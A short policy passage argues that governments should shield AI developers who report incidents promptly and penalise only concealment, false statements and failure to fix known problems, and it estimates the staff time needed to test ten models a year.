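Governments should explicitly protect developers who are candid. A high test score, or an incident that the developer reports promptly, could lead to more testing or stronger safeguards, but officials would fine developers only for concealment, false statements and failure to fix a known problem. Some developers would escape punishment for careless work because they had admitted it early, but the government would hear about more incidents in time to limit the damage.

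Applying the same rules to every developer takes more staff, though perhaps not many. If a full test occupies six people for 20 working days, testing ten models a year would take 1,200 days of staff time, or about six full-time testers. The computing and secure facilities would probably cost more than the salaries. Officials would also have to give up the power to excuse a favoured company or make an example of a critic, which some governments may find harder to accept than the expense.
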